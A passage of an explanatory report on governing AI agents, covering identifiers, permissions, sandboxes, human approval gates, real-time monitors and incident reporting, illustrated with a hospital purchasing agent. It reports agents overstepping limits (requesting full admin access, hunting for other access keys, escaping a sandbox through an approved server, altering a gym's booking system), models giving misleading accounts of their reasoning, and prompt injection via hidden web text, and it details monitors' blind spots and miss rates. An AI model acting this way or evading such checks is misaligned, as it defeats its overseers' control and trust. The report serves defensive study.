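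People who run open-weight models on their own machines may have no company to issue them an identifier, so strict identifier requirements could lock them out. Chan and colleagues propose a free, automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. This would make identifiers easy to get, but it would not show that their holders are trustworthy.

Criminals could also borrow or steal identifiers. An owner might lend one out, or use it to buy goods for someone else, as an adult can buy alcohol for a teenager. If someone steals an identifier, its innocent owner may get the blame. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an identifier as conclusive evidence.

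### Privacy and anonymity

A lasting identifier lets websites compare what they know about an agent and the person it works for, much as cookies let advertisers follow someone from site to site. Login providers are well placed to collect this information because an agent may use the same provider for every service. South and colleagues call this a potential "single point of surveillance".

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) add that weaker anonymity could endanger people and deter whistleblowers. Identifiers could also help attackers find valuable targets. For example, if criminals learned which services a wealthy person's agent uses, they could plant malicious instructions in those services.

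Their main reply is that linking an agent to a person does not require publishing the person's name. A car's number plate is visible to everyone, but the owner's details are kept in a separate register. In the same way, a trusted intermediary could hold the names of agents' users and release them only when the law requires it, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The risk then moves to the intermediary, since its database could leak or a government could pressure it to disclose names.

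Another remedy is to give the agent a different pseudonym at each service, so that the services cannot combine their records. But this conflicts with one purpose of identifiers. In the scenario where an agent floods several services, each service would report a different name, and the complaints would look unrelated to the deployer unless it kept a list connecting the pseudonyms. Someone must be able to connect them for a stop order to have a clear target.

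Cryptography can reduce the conflict. With selective disclosure, an agent can prove one fact, such as having permission to view medical data, without revealing whose agent it is. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes an identity system for agents that includes selective disclosure. South considers the approach promising but expects it to be hard to combine with existing login standards and regulations.

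A simpler safeguard is to identify organisations rather than individuals where possible. Meunier and Major advise tying signing keys to a company or role, because a key tied to a person could be used to track them. The hospital loses little if suppliers know that it buys gloves, but a patient whose agent contacts an addiction clinic has far more to lose from being identified. The clinic may need only proof that a real person will attend.

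### The power of those who issue credentials

If services start to require credentials, the issuers can decide which agents take part in online life. South warns of a two-tiered web, where identified agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions. An issuer could charge high fees, favour its own products or refuse a competitor. Incompatible systems from different vendors would make this worse, because an agent might need a separate identity for each.

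Issuers can also do their job badly. Chan, Wei and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. The least trustworthy sites may have had the most to gain from a certificate. A weak certifier of agents could also attract the least trustworthy customers.

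Several designs try to avoid a central issuer. Web Bot Auth lets anyone with a web address publish a key, so a signature proves very little. Verifiable credentials, a standard from the web standards body W3C, are signed statements that an agent can carry between services without one provider approving each use. South and colleagues consider them better for privacy, but replacing today's login systems with them would mean rebuilding well-tested tools for renewing and cancelling access. They expect combinations of verifiable credentials and existing login systems to be the most practical.

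*Binding Agent ID* (2025) goes further with a prototype that verifies the operator with a biometric check, stores identities on a blockchain and produces a cryptographic proof that the agent is running its registered code. The proof would prevent someone from secretly substituting a different program, but it does not show that the registered program is safe. A supplier seeking compensation may also still need someone to connect the operator's record to a legal name and address. The hospital's existing account with the supplier provides that connection for the gloves order, but an agent from an unknown buyer has nothing equivalent.

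## How are an agent's permissions set and limited?

Deployers usually follow the principle of least privilege, giving an agent only the access its current task needs. They layer several controls, withholding some tools, tying access to the task, capping spending, isolating the agent from other files and networks, and requiring a person to approve the most serious actions. The evidence is weakest for human approval. In an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, 86% approved a dangerous command.

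### Why a fixed list of rights fails

Companies usually give employees and programs fixed permissions that match their roles. This suits stable work, but an agent's needs change from one step to the next. The hospital's purchasing agent needs access to suppliers' websites while it compares prices, and to the payment service a few minutes later. If it had access to both all night, hidden text on a website could lead it to make a payment. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider without access tricks a program that has it.

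A shorter list of approved suppliers can also fail. Suppose a manufacturer recalls the hospital's usual gloves and only a new supplier has stock. The agent cannot order from that supplier, so a hurried manager might give it permanent access to every supplier.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests giving agents standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo. For high-stakes work, an agent would receive access only when needed and lose it when the task ends. The permission could also specify the exact operation allowed, such as reading certain rows of a database.

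Someone still has to decide which permissions a task needs, and agents can be poor judges of this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that when someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check blocked the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching files for other access keys.

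### Withheld tools, narrow access and spending limits

The simplest way to limit an agent is to leave a tool out. If a hospital's agent has no function for changing a supplier's bank details, no instruction can make it use one. This works only if the remaining tools are narrow. An agent without an email tool can still send messages if it can run any program and reach the internet.

South and colleagues point out that blocking whole tools or websites is a blunt method. Unlike a delegation credential, it gives the service no information about what the agent may do. A person could give an assistant separate credentials for work and private life, so that a service can refuse to let it use information from work documents to fill in a personal form.

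An agent can have too much access even to a website it needs for its task. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) highlighted an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The agent altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The agent needed to use the booking system, but it did not need access to other people's bookings. The gym was in the best position to enforce that limit because its system accepted the changes.

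South and colleagues compare two ways of letting an agent buy a flight. The user can give the agent a card number and tell it to stay within a budget, but an attacker who tricks the agent may get the number. It is safer for the booking service to store the card and enforce the limit itself.

A limit on each payment would not have stopped the ten orders of $4,900 in the earlier example, so the hospital also needs a limit on the total. A total limit can still fail when several instances spend at once. Suppose $5,000 remains and two instances each request $4,000 at the same time. If the payment service checks both requests before it records either, it will approve $8,000. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) prevents this by reserving the money against both limits before it issues a credential that works only once.

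Rate limits, such as a maximum number of requests per hour, similarly restrict other actions. They slow an agent that is probing a system or repeating a mistake, but they cannot stop it from causing serious harm with one action.

### Isolation of files and network

A sandbox restricts what an agent's programs can reach, whichever tool the agent uses. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes two boundaries in Claude Code. File isolation limits which folders the agent can use, and network isolation limits which servers it can contact.

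A sandbox's limits on file access and network access are each weak without the other. An agent with an open internet connection could send an attacker any sensitive file it can read. An agent that can change any file could alter the system files that keep it inside the sandbox and then go online.

In Claude Code, the computer's operating system enforces both boundaries, so they also apply to any program the agent starts. Network traffic passes through a proxy, a separate program outside the sandbox that checks each destination and asks the user about new ones. In the cloud version, the real credentials for publishing code also stay outside the sandbox, so an agent that searched it would not find them. The agent sends a request with a limited credential, and the proxy checks where the code is going before adding the real one.

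Sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84% in Anthropic's own use, because the agent could work freely inside the sandbox. But an agent can get out through an approved connection. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the one server they could use to install software. Anthropic acknowledges that sandboxes also take work to maintain, since someone has to configure each new capability. Sandboxes help less when the task requires acting outside them. The hospital's agent has to contact and pay suppliers, and network rules cannot block foolish orders while allowing sensible ones.

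### Two orders at the hospital

With all these layers, the hospital's permissions might look like this.

| Action | Permission | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Read stock levels | Always allowed | A read-only account on the inventory database |
| Request prices | Approved suppliers, 60 requests an hour | The network proxy |
| Place and pay for orders | Approved suppliers, up to 5,000 dollars per order and 12,000 dollars a night | The payment service |
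| Place larger orders | Only after the purchasing manager approves | The payment service |
| Start sub-agents | Up to six, for price requests only, ten minutes each | The authorisation server |
| Add suppliers or change bank details | Never | No tool for it, and the finance system refuses the agent's credentials |
| Read patient records or staff email | Never | File and network isolation |

On Tuesday the gloves run low. The agent reads the stock level, its sub-agents collect prices, and it orders 300 boxes at $8 each from an approved supplier. The $2,400 total is within both limits, so the payment service pays without involving anyone.

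On Wednesday, hidden text on a supplier's website announces a new bank account and offers a discount for an immediate deposit of $4,900, which is too small to trigger a request to the manager. Even if the agent is misled by the message and tries to pay, the hospital does not lose the money. The payment service rejects the payment because the account is not on its list, which the agent cannot change.

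A subtler fraud could comply with every row of the table. If an approved supplier raised its price to $48 a box, an order for 100 boxes would cost $4,800 and be allowed. The nightly limit would stop the third such order, so the hospital would lose less than $12,000 that night. To stop the first order, the hospital would need a rule requiring reasonable prices or a monitor that flags unusual ones.

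### What sub-agents inherit

Tomašev and colleagues want an agent to pass on only the permissions that a sub-agent's smaller task requires, so that an attacker who takes over the sub-agent gains very little.

*SentinelAgent* (2026), a security design for federal agencies' multi-agent systems, expresses the narrowing rule as σᵢ₊₁ ⊆ σᵢ, where the scope σᵢ is the set of actions that delegation i in a chain permits. Each delegation can permit only actions that the previous one permitted. Because the first delegation comes from a human, no agent in the chain can do anything that the human did not allow the first agent to do.

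A rule that no sub-agent may have more authority than its parent limits the kinds of action sub-agents can take, but not their combined amounts. If a purchasing agent could place orders of up to $5,000 and gave six sub-agents the same right, they could together spend $30,000 by placing one order each without breaking the rule. Sub-agents that spend money need to draw on a shared budget.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose limiting which permissions an agent may pass on. An agent may be good at placing orders but unable to judge whether another agent is trustworthy, so the hospital's agent can delegate price requests but not orders. If an agent has to delegate something riskier, an outside party could check the transfer first.

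An agent can use even a narrow permission for a task that nobody requested. A sub-agent's instructions come from its parent agent but appear where a user's request normally would, so the task looks authorised. Anthropic's Claude Code checks the task when the parent hands it over, while the user's original words are still available for comparison. It also checks the sub-agent's actions before the results go back to the parent, in case something the sub-agent read has misled it.

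### Responsibility along the chain

Suppose the hospital's agent hires a freight company's agent, which hires a courier's agent, and the courier loses the gloves. Under the scheme in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, liability follows the contracts, so the hospital claims against the freight company, which claims against the courier. The freight company cannot avoid liability by blaming the courier, and it must also check the courier's work and pass on signed evidence that it did so.

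Longer chains are harder because the hospital cannot realistically inspect an agent five steps away. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", which are set points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human for new authority.

Software cannot pay compensation, so an agent's acceptance of liability means little unless a company or insurer will pay. Asking a human for approval is more reliable in theory, but Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which people without real control are included mainly to take the blame. A manager who receives 300 approval requests an hour would have 12 seconds for each and would still be responsible for all of them.

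### Do people catch dangerous actions?

An approval gate makes an agent wait for a human decision. The Singapore AI Safety Institute notes that IMDA's framework recommends gates for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has chosen to restrict. OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world effects, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets a person correct the details of an action before it runs.

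Even selective approval gates need many reviewers. If a million agents each take 200 actions a day and 1% of those actions need 30 seconds of human review, people must make two million decisions a day. That is about 16,700 hours of work, or roughly 2,100 people each making 960 decisions over eight hours without a break. Covering all seven days with reviewers who work five days a week would take about 2,900 people.

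The best evidence on how well users make such decisions comes from programming. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, compared with 93% in an earlier account. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate alone does not show that users are careless.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they believed was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

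Human review, often recommended as a second line of defence, added very little in this test. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 89.6%, slightly more than the AI model alone.

Fatigue explains part of the result. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. But 17% is already very low, so fewer requests alone would not fix the problem. The testers were also working on someone else's code in a test environment, where a mistake would not harm them. People protecting their own database might do better. Anthropic, which was about to make auto mode the default, also had an interest in the outcome.

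Its data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

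Auto mode is worse at catching mistakes that agents make while trying to be helpful. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, it let 17% through, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who actually read every request.

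Users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. However, in a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%). The higher interruption rate is therefore weak evidence that experienced users catch dangerous actions.

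People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but they show that users read the plans. The purchasing manager, who might see two large orders a week, is better placed to review them carefully than a programmer who sees a hundred commands a day. Tomašev and colleagues suggest making approval harder when the stakes or the uncertainty are high, for instance by requiring a written reason, but not for routine steps.

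Attackers may also target the reviewer. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to wear people down with requests or give a harmful action a harmless-sounding summary. A gate should therefore show the manager the actual order and bank account from the payment service, not the agent's description of them.

### Strict limits or earned autonomy

ASD (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents gradually, enforce strict privilege controls and use agents only for low-risk tasks. Few would object to this for a new agent in a power station, but strict limits make an agent much less useful, and the people who work with it can often loosen them.

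Strict permission limits protect users less than moderate ones if users turn the strict ones off, and programmers routinely loosen or disable theirs. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let commands run without approval, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a company where engineers hated approving requests, but skipping approval was too dangerous for the company to allow.

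Automated review is one compromise. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though this may be because keen users adopted it first. The engineer in *Running auto mode in production* uses it for all his own coding but personally checks the comments Claude writes on colleagues' work. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

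An agent's permissions can also depend on its record. The Singapore AI Safety Institute wants greater freedom to be "earned rather than granted by default", and Tomašev and colleagues would start agents with low spending caps and compulsory oversight, then relax both as the agents' records improve. The hospital might limit its agent to $500 per order at first, then raise the limit to $5,000 after six good months.

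A good record can still mislead. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can build one by taking only easy tasks. Rare errors also take a long time to appear. By the rule of 3/*n*, a thousand flawless orders show only that the error rate is probably below 0.3%, and they are even weaker evidence about orders ten times as large. If the developer replaces the underlying model, the record describes the old system, so the hospital should lower the limit again. This requires the developer to tell the hospital about the change.

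Earned autonomy is therefore most convincing for frequent, reversible work, where errors show up quickly and do little harm. For payments and health data, Tomašev and colleagues propose compulsory checks that no agent may skip to save time or money.

### Agents on a deployer's own machine

A developer that hosts an agent can enforce limits on its own servers. When the agent runs on the deployer's machine, the developer can only supply sensible default settings, and with open-source software the deployer can change those. The Singapore AI Safety Institute concludes that much of the responsibility then passes to the deployer.

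Default permissions are often risky. Huawei Cloud warns that OpenClaw without isolation runs with the user's permissions on the host machine, so an attacker who takes over the agent also gains control of the machine. It recommends running the agent in a separate private network. Anthropic advises deployers to use a dedicated virtual machine for agents that operate a computer, and China's industry ministry has told deployers not to let agents use administrator privileges.

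Inside a company, the IT department can enforce this advice by blocking network connections, withholding administrator rights and, in Claude Code, fixing the permission mode for all staff. A private owner has no IT department and can remove any restriction on the machine. A sandbox protects owners from their agents, but other people lose any protection it gives them if the owner switches it off.

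The services an agent uses can also limit what it does, wherever it runs. A bank can cap payments, and a gym can refuse changes to other people's bookings. For this reason, South and colleagues intend their delegation credentials to work for both local and hosted agents. But each service can limit only what passes through it. An agent with accounts at three payment services, each with a daily limit of $5,000, can spend $15,000 a day unless the services share their records.

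## How can very large numbers of agents be monitored?

People review agents' past actions in activity logs and use real-time monitors that can flag or block actions as they happen. Among millions of sessions, harmful ones are so rare that even a very accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Companies therefore check in stages and focus on risky actions. No company can see every agent, so researchers also propose sharing incident reports and tracking the whole market.

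### What an activity log contains

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that an agent can automatically keep a far more detailed record of its work than an employee would. The Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends recording an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including the plans it rejected. For the hospital's order of gloves, an entry might look like this.

| Field | Example |
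|---|---|
| Time and instance | Tuesday, 02:14:07, purchasing agent, instance 17 |
| Authority | Delegation credential from the purchasing manager, valid until 06:00 |
| Input | 40 boxes in stock; price lists from three suppliers |
| Tool call | Order 300 boxes at 8 dollars each from an approved supplier |
| Result | Order accepted, 2,400 dollars paid |
| Stated reasoning | Rejected a cheaper offer because delivery would take three weeks |
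| Links | The six sub-agents' entries and a code from the previous entry |

The stated reasoning is the least reliable field in the record. In experiments the Institute cites, the models' explanations attributed an answer to logical argument when the models had actually used a hint they were not supposed to use. An investigator should give more weight to the tool call and the payment.

A log is weak evidence if someone can change it unnoticed. An agent or employee with access to the log could delete the record of a mistake. Linking the entries with hashes, which are short codes calculated from data, makes such changes easier to detect. The software calculates each code from the new entry *e* and the previous code: *h*ₙ = H(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁). If someone alters entry 40, its code no longer matches, and neither do the codes after it. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all,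 so the organization using the agent should regularly send the latest code to an outsider, such as its auditor. Checking the log against these saved codes reveals altered entries but not actions that the software never recorded. To find those, an investigator needs records from other parties to the agent's transactions, such as suppliers or banks.

Some harm takes a long time to appear. Chan gives the example of an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff, and whose bias might show only across many hires. Companies may therefore have to keep an agent's logs long after it has stopped, and combine them with the logs of any new agent that continues its work.

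Storing the logs is fairly easy. If each entry takes up five kilobytes, the 200 million daily actions in the earlier example would produce about one terabyte of logs a day, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. But at ten seconds per entry, reading one day's log would take about 69,000 people eight hours.

### How a real-time monitor works

A real-time monitor doesn't need to store anything. Chan compares it to a filter in a messaging app that deletes an abusive message without keeping the conversation. Some cloud companies let business customers use language models without logging but still check for abuse. This protects the customers' secrets but leaves little to investigate later. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by searching old runs, which it couldn't have done if it had kept none.

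Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented example of a monitor. Anthropic describes how it handles each action.

1. Fixed rules allow actions that seem harmless, such as reading a file or editing one in the project folder.
2. An AI model checks everything else, including web requests and new sub-agents. It gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the answer is to block, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning in writing.
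4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. It also doesn't receive the results of tool calls, because these can contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, it sometimes can't trace where the agent got a detail. If an agent cancels a computing job by number, for example, the reviewing model may have no way to check whether the agent looked up the number or invented it.

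### Who can watch from where

Each party sees a different part of an agent's activity. The last column shows what each can still see if the owner runs an open-weight model on a private machine.

| Who watches | What it can notice | What it usually misses | On a private machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Its own agents' actions and results | How the same product behaves elsewhere | Everything, if the owner sets up monitoring |
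| Model developer | Inputs and outputs on its servers, across many customers | What happens after an output leaves | Nothing |
| Cloud platform | Computing use and network connections | The purpose of the work | Nothing |
| Counterparty | Requests from many deployers' agents | What those agents do elsewhere | The same requests |
| Regulator | What companies report or must hand over | Whatever nobody recorded or reported | Reports from counterparties and victims |

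The party an agent deals with is the only outsider whose direct view of it stays the same as the number of agents grows. A supplier that sells to hundreds of hospitals may also be the first to notice that many of their agents have made the same mistake.

Chan suggests that banks and other services could use this position to admit only agents that are monitored in certain ways. Agents that operate a browser could avoid this check, but he expects many owners to prefer the connections that services build for agents, because they are more convenient. The law could also encourage monitoring by counting it in an owner's favour when their agent causes harm. Neither incentive would do much to deter an owner who intends harm.

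Even without a private machine, an owner can keep any one company from seeing everything an agent does. Chan notes that users may build an agent from several companies' systems, each too minor to seem worth monitoring.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose agents run 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

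| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | About 10,000 | About 10,100 |
| Not flagged | 1 | About 9,989,900 | About 9,989,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. In general, the share of real alarms is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of sessions that are harmful, *s* is the share of harmful sessions that the monitor flags, and *f* is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. Here *p* is 0.00001, so false alarms outnumber real ones even though *f* is small.

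Catching every harmful session would add only one real alarm a day. Reducing false alarms would help far more, but *f* would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.001%, before half the alarms were real. By the rule of 3/*n*, a monitor would have to check 300,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm to show that it met that standard.

Spending five minutes on each alarm would take about 840 hours a day, or 105 reviewers working eight hours each. Nearly all the alarms would be false, which could make the reviewers careless. If they recognised danger only as often as the testers in Anthropic's experiment (13.6%), they would find about 13 of the 99 real cases. Trained reviewers who expected to find attacks would probably do better.

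### Staged review and sampling

A second, slower check can remove most false alarms before a person sees them. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions by its own staff's agents, the quick first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second check reduced this to 0.4%. But the second check also approved some dangerous actions that the first had caught. In the test on 52 unauthorised actions, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to the 17% already mentioned.

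If a second check worked equally well on the 10,100 alarms, it would leave about 470 false alarms and 88 real ones. About one alarm in six would then be real, and six reviewers could handle all the alarms. However, adding the second check would mean missing 11 more harmful sessions each day.

At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, auto mode would wrongly block about 800,000 of every 200 million actions a day. Anthropic makes this tolerable by returning most blocks to the agent, so a false alarm usually leads to one more attempt and takes no human time.

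Another way to reduce false alarms is to monitor only the riskier sessions. Suppose 5% of the 10 million sessions involve payments or deletions, and these include 90 of the 100 harmful ones. Monitoring only this group would produce about 500 false alarms and 89 real ones, but would miss all ten harmful sessions in the other 95%.

A random sample of the remaining sessions would rarely catch those ten. If reviewers examined 1% of them, or 95,000 sessions a day, they would find a harmful one about every ten days. The sample would still help check whether the company was right about where the risks are. If reviewers found one every day, the company would have to widen its monitoring.

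### AI monitors and their blind spots

Only software can check 200 million actions a day, and judging whether an action matches a user's request usually takes an AI model. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, nobody has verified that AI models used for oversight reliably pursue the goals people set. AI companies increasingly use these models to oversee their internal agents, which makes it harder for staff to tell whether the companies' safety processes work.

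A monitor may also share blind spots with the agents it watches, like the bank's five fraud-detecting agents in the earlier example. Auto mode used one Claude model to review the actions of others. A model from another developer might catch some of the fraud that a Claude model misses, and a fixed limit on payments would reduce the loss even if the fraud goes undetected.

Researchers are studying whether a weaker model that people have more reason to trust can help them monitor a very capable one. The Institute also describes a proposed "Scientist AI", which would estimate the probability that another system's action would break a safety rule, and block the action if the risk was too high. The Scientist AI would not act in the world itself.

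### Patterns across many agents

Some problems are visible only when someone looks at many agents together. Chan's examples include price collusion, which a monitor might detect because the prices move together, and large numbers of agents moving money at once.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same purchasing agent, and each agent has a 1% chance of doubling its usual order on any day. On a normal day, about ten would do so, and rarely more than 20. If 60 agents doubled their orders on the same day after reading a false rumour of a shortage, every order could be within its hospital's limits, but the agent's developer or a large supplier could see that something unusual had happened.

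Such monitoring also produces false alarms, because a real shortage would produce the same pattern. It requires someone to combine data from many deployers, with identifiers for the agents involved. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists monitoring groups of agents among its research priorities, partly to detect coordinated cyberattacks.

### How well current monitors work

Results for auto mode vary greatly between tests. In one test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that auto mode missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after improvements. Some attacks in the second round were new to Anthropic, so the improvement did not come only from learning known attacks.

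BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a much harder test. The researchers wrote ambiguous tasks in which the things an agent was allowed to change were close to things it was not allowed to change. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions and wrongly blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
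| Apollo's artificial attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 11% |
| 52 real actions beyond what users had authorised | 17% |
| 142 unauthorised actions in ambiguous tasks | 81% |

The tests used different versions and tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable. But auto mode seems much better at recognising attacks than at working out what a user meant to allow. Some misses also resulted from checking only risky actions. About 50 of the 115 misses in BestHub's figures never reached the reviewing model because the fixed rules had already allowed them.

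Another evaluation shows that a safe result may owe little to the monitor. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in web pages and other material. With auto mode on, none of its 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts had succeeded against recent Claude models without extra safeguards, so auto mode had little to prevent. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded when the model had full access and 5.83% when OpenAI's automatic review was on, which is clearer evidence that a monitor can help. OpenAI has since updated that review.

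Performance is harder to measure in ordinary use because a company cannot count harmful sessions that raised no alarm. The software company Gusto reports that auto mode blocked something in about 10% of its sessions, but this figure does not show how many of the blocks were correct.

### Reporting incidents

Monitoring at one company does little for others unless the company shares what it finds. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They identify seven choices in designing a reporting system:

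- its purpose;
- who reports, and to whom;
- whether it covers safety, security or rights;
- whether it includes near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not;
- whether reporting is compulsory;
- who may know the reporter's identity;
- what happens after a report.

A system's purpose affects most of the other choices. A system for learning needs people to admit mistakes, while one for accountability may punish people for them, so few systems do both well. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems may be necessary.

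America's Aviation Safety Reporting System is the usual model for learning from incidents. The space agency NASA runs it, so pilots do not report to the agency that regulates them. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined a similar system for railways. AI developers may behave more like the railways, because they compete intensely and already disclose little technical information.

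Compulsory reporting does not depend on companies' goodwill. Wei and Heim cite research which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state officials reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%. However, some of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. A reporting rule for agents would therefore need careful definitions.

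Near misses are valuable because they are common. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If a web page misleads a hospital's agent into paying a fraudulent account but the payment service blocks the payment, the hospital loses nothing. However, other hospitals' agents may have read the same page, and a quick report could protect those hospitals.

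Reports also have to reach someone who can fix the problem. In a European survey, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the seller, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told the government. The hospital would probably contact the firm that built its agent, which might not tell the model developer. The form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) records the model's version, the system's autonomy level and its connections to tools, which would help a developer recognise the same fault in different products.

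Chan and colleagues suggest that agents could file reports themselves, since they may detect effects that their developers cannot. They acknowledge that the system would have to filter out useless reports. If a million agents each filed one mistaken report every 1,000 days, the system would receive 1,000 a day.

The main argument for incident reporting is that nobody can list every possible harm in advance. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that many risks may become apparent only after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that reporting is relatively cheap, because a company bears the cost only when something goes wrong. This underestimates the cost of reporting incidents that involve agents, since the company may first have to search millions of sessions to find them.

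The number of incident reports is a poor measure of danger. If reports double while the number of sessions grows tenfold, the number of reports per session has fallen by 80%. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore recommends estimating use and harm separately. It also notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but does not require this of the companies that deploy them. Deployers have to report only if they use a system that the law classes as high-risk, and a hospital's purchasing agent probably isn't one.

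### Shared telemetry and tracking the whole market

Telemetry is data that software automatically sends about its own operation. If the hospital and its supplier record it differently, an investigator may be unable to match an order in one log with a delivery in the other. A shared standard could require both to use the same order number, agent identifier and time format. The Singapore AI Safety Institute finds that such standards are emerging, but most monitoring still takes place inside individual systems.

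*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the American standards agency NIST, reports similar gaps. It draws on a review of 87 papers and workshops with about 200 outside experts and more than ten federal agencies. Participants described problems with logging across scattered systems and a lack of information sharing. They had not agreed on how often to monitor or how much of the work people should check.

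Tracking the whole market would reveal trends that no single log contains. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's proposals include studying who uses large amounts of computing power, collecting usage data from AI companies, and tracing where open-weight models came from. Determined people can evade almost every kind of monitoring, but the Institute compares tracing tools to fingerprinting, which is useful even though some criminals avoid it.

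AI companies' own use of agents is a particular gap in monitoring. Many of the known failures happened inside these companies, often long before outsiders heard of them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that companies may avoid legal duties by treating internal agents as "research", even when the agents are used in everyday operations. The Institute suggests secure systems that would show authorities how companies use their most consequential models internally.

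### Privacy and trade secrets

Monitoring agents also means monitoring the people they work for. Chan warns that monitoring people through their agents may even be easier than monitoring them directly, because one company handles so much of an agent's activity. A few companies also dominate the cloud market, so monitoring all their customers would come close to monitoring much of society.

Businesses have their own reasons to object. The hospital's log reveals what it pays each supplier, and a software company's log may contain its unreleased code. Logs also attract thieves, so companies have to protect them separately, as Google advises. Wei and Heim expect fear of competitors and lawsuits to discourage developers from sharing information about incidents. Even so, competing aircraft manufacturers pool their accident data, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute considers a model for AI.

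Chan proposes to address the privacy objection by limiting how much detail people can see and how many records they can open. Most researchers would receive only totals. A regulator could see records without names, but would have to convince an independent adjudicator before identifying anyone. Where the risk is higher, a regulator could collect names routinely, as the American futures regulator does for large traders to add up their trades across brokers.

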